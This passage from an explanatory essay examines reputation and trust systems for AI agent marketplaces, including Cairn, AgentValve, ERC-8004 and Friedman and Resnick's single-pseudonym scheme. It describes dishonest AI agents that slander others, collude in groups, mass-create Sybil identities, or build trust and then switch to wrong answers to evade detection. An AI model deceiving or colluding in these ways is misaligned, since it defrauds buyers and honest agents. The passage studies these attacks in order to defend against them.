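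- **Slander:** Other agents gave everybody the lowest rating. This caused almost no false accusations while slanderers were a minority, but as they approached half of the population, Cairn flagged nearly all the honest agents.
- **Collusion:** Groups that praised their own members and gave outsiders the lowest rating were also detectable only while they were in the minority.
- **Camouflage:** Some agents answered correctly at first and then switched to wrong answers. Cairn detected 95% of them during the simulated period, and the rest when the researchers extended it.

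Caution could make detection worse. When agents dealt only with partners that had a score of at least 0.5 and enough ratings, the F1 measure fell to 0.07, because agents stopped dealing with suspected liars and so produced no more evidence against them. Such a filter also excludes newcomers, who have no ratings and can never get any. Some agents have to keep testing unknown and distrusted agents even though this leaves them worse off, as the interrogators do in Sarkadi and colleagues' model.

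An honest majority is good protection only if a majority is expensive to create. At Base's prices, 1,000 extra ratings would cost $2.70. Chard and colleagues accept that Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat.

They also used an AI model to rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents' popularity on the site had almost no relation to these ratings (a correlation of 0.02). A second AI model's ratings mostly agreed with the first's (0.85). These results are good evidence that popularity measures something other than what the models rated, but weaker evidence that the ratings are right, since both models may rate the same style of writing highly.

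### Limiting what a false reputation can steal

Another approach is to limit the harm that false ratings can do. In Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve, each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and buyers can pay a stranger only through a chain of agents with enough unused trust between them. Each payment reserves trust along the chain. The buyer releases that trust if satisfied and permanently uses it up if not.

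Suppose two honest agents each extend 10 units of trust to a dishonest seller. The seller can create 10,000 identities that all vouch for one another, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to draw on those 20 units of trust, so honest buyers can never have more than 20 units at risk at one time. Simulated attacks with up to 10,000 false identities stayed within the limit, and approving a common payment cost roughly 4 to 21 cents.

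Dishonest buyers could attack the system by leaving false complaints that use up honest agents' trust. They must first pay honest sellers and rate them well. If chains can have no more than four links, each dollar spent this way destroys at most three dollars of trust.

AgentValve limits losses but does not make anybody honest. A seller may still find it worthwhile to steal the 20. It also relies on a group of trusted agents to start the network. A new provider can pay a fee to get its first unit of trust from one of them, so AgentValve, too, charges newcomers.

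### Fixed identities, privacy and open entry

Requiring everyone to use a verified legal identity would stop most whitewashing, but some people have good reasons to hide their identity. Friedman and Resnick mention members of AIDS support groups, who could suffer if acquaintances found out about their condition. A machine needs no privacy for itself, but its record can expose its owner. A shopping agent's purchases, for example, may reveal its owner's illness as clearly as a post in a support group would.

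Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise in which each person can obtain only one pseudonym for a given community. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity and certifies the pseudonym without seeing it, as if signing through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Others can verify that the holder has no second certified pseudonym, but nobody, including the intermediary, can link the pseudonym to a person. The holder can escape a bad record only by borrowing somebody else's identity.

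A single pseudonym for all online trade would make a cheat's bad record follow them everywhere, but it would also link purchases that people want to keep apart. Separate pseudonyms for each market protect privacy better but give cheats more fresh starts.

For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the owner. If each program had its own, an owner could escape a bad record by copying the program. If all of an owner's agents in a market shared one pseudonym, a dishonest agent would damage the reputation of the rest, which would give the owner a strong reason to test them. Sharing a pseudonym would also make slander more harmful, because a false accusation against one agent would hurt them all.

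ERC-8004 makes an identity a token that its owner can sell, so a cheat can buy a good record. But Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Steven Tadelis in which sellers have a reason to stay honest until they leave, because they can then sell their names. Customers would still need to know when a name has changed hands.

A market can let newcomers make small deals without a certified pseudonym. In this section's first example, starting again cost 5 and others discovered 60% of lies, which deters any lie that gains less than 3. A market like that could let anonymous newcomers trade as long as they could gain less than 3 in total by cheating in all their open deals, and require a certified pseudonym above that. Opening more accounts would not help a cheat, because each would cost 5 and bring in less than 3. Friedman and Resnick find that starting small is less efficient than having newcomers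 pay dues by letting established players cheat them. But starting small spares newcomers those dues and keeps the market open to people who cannot or do not want to prove who they are.
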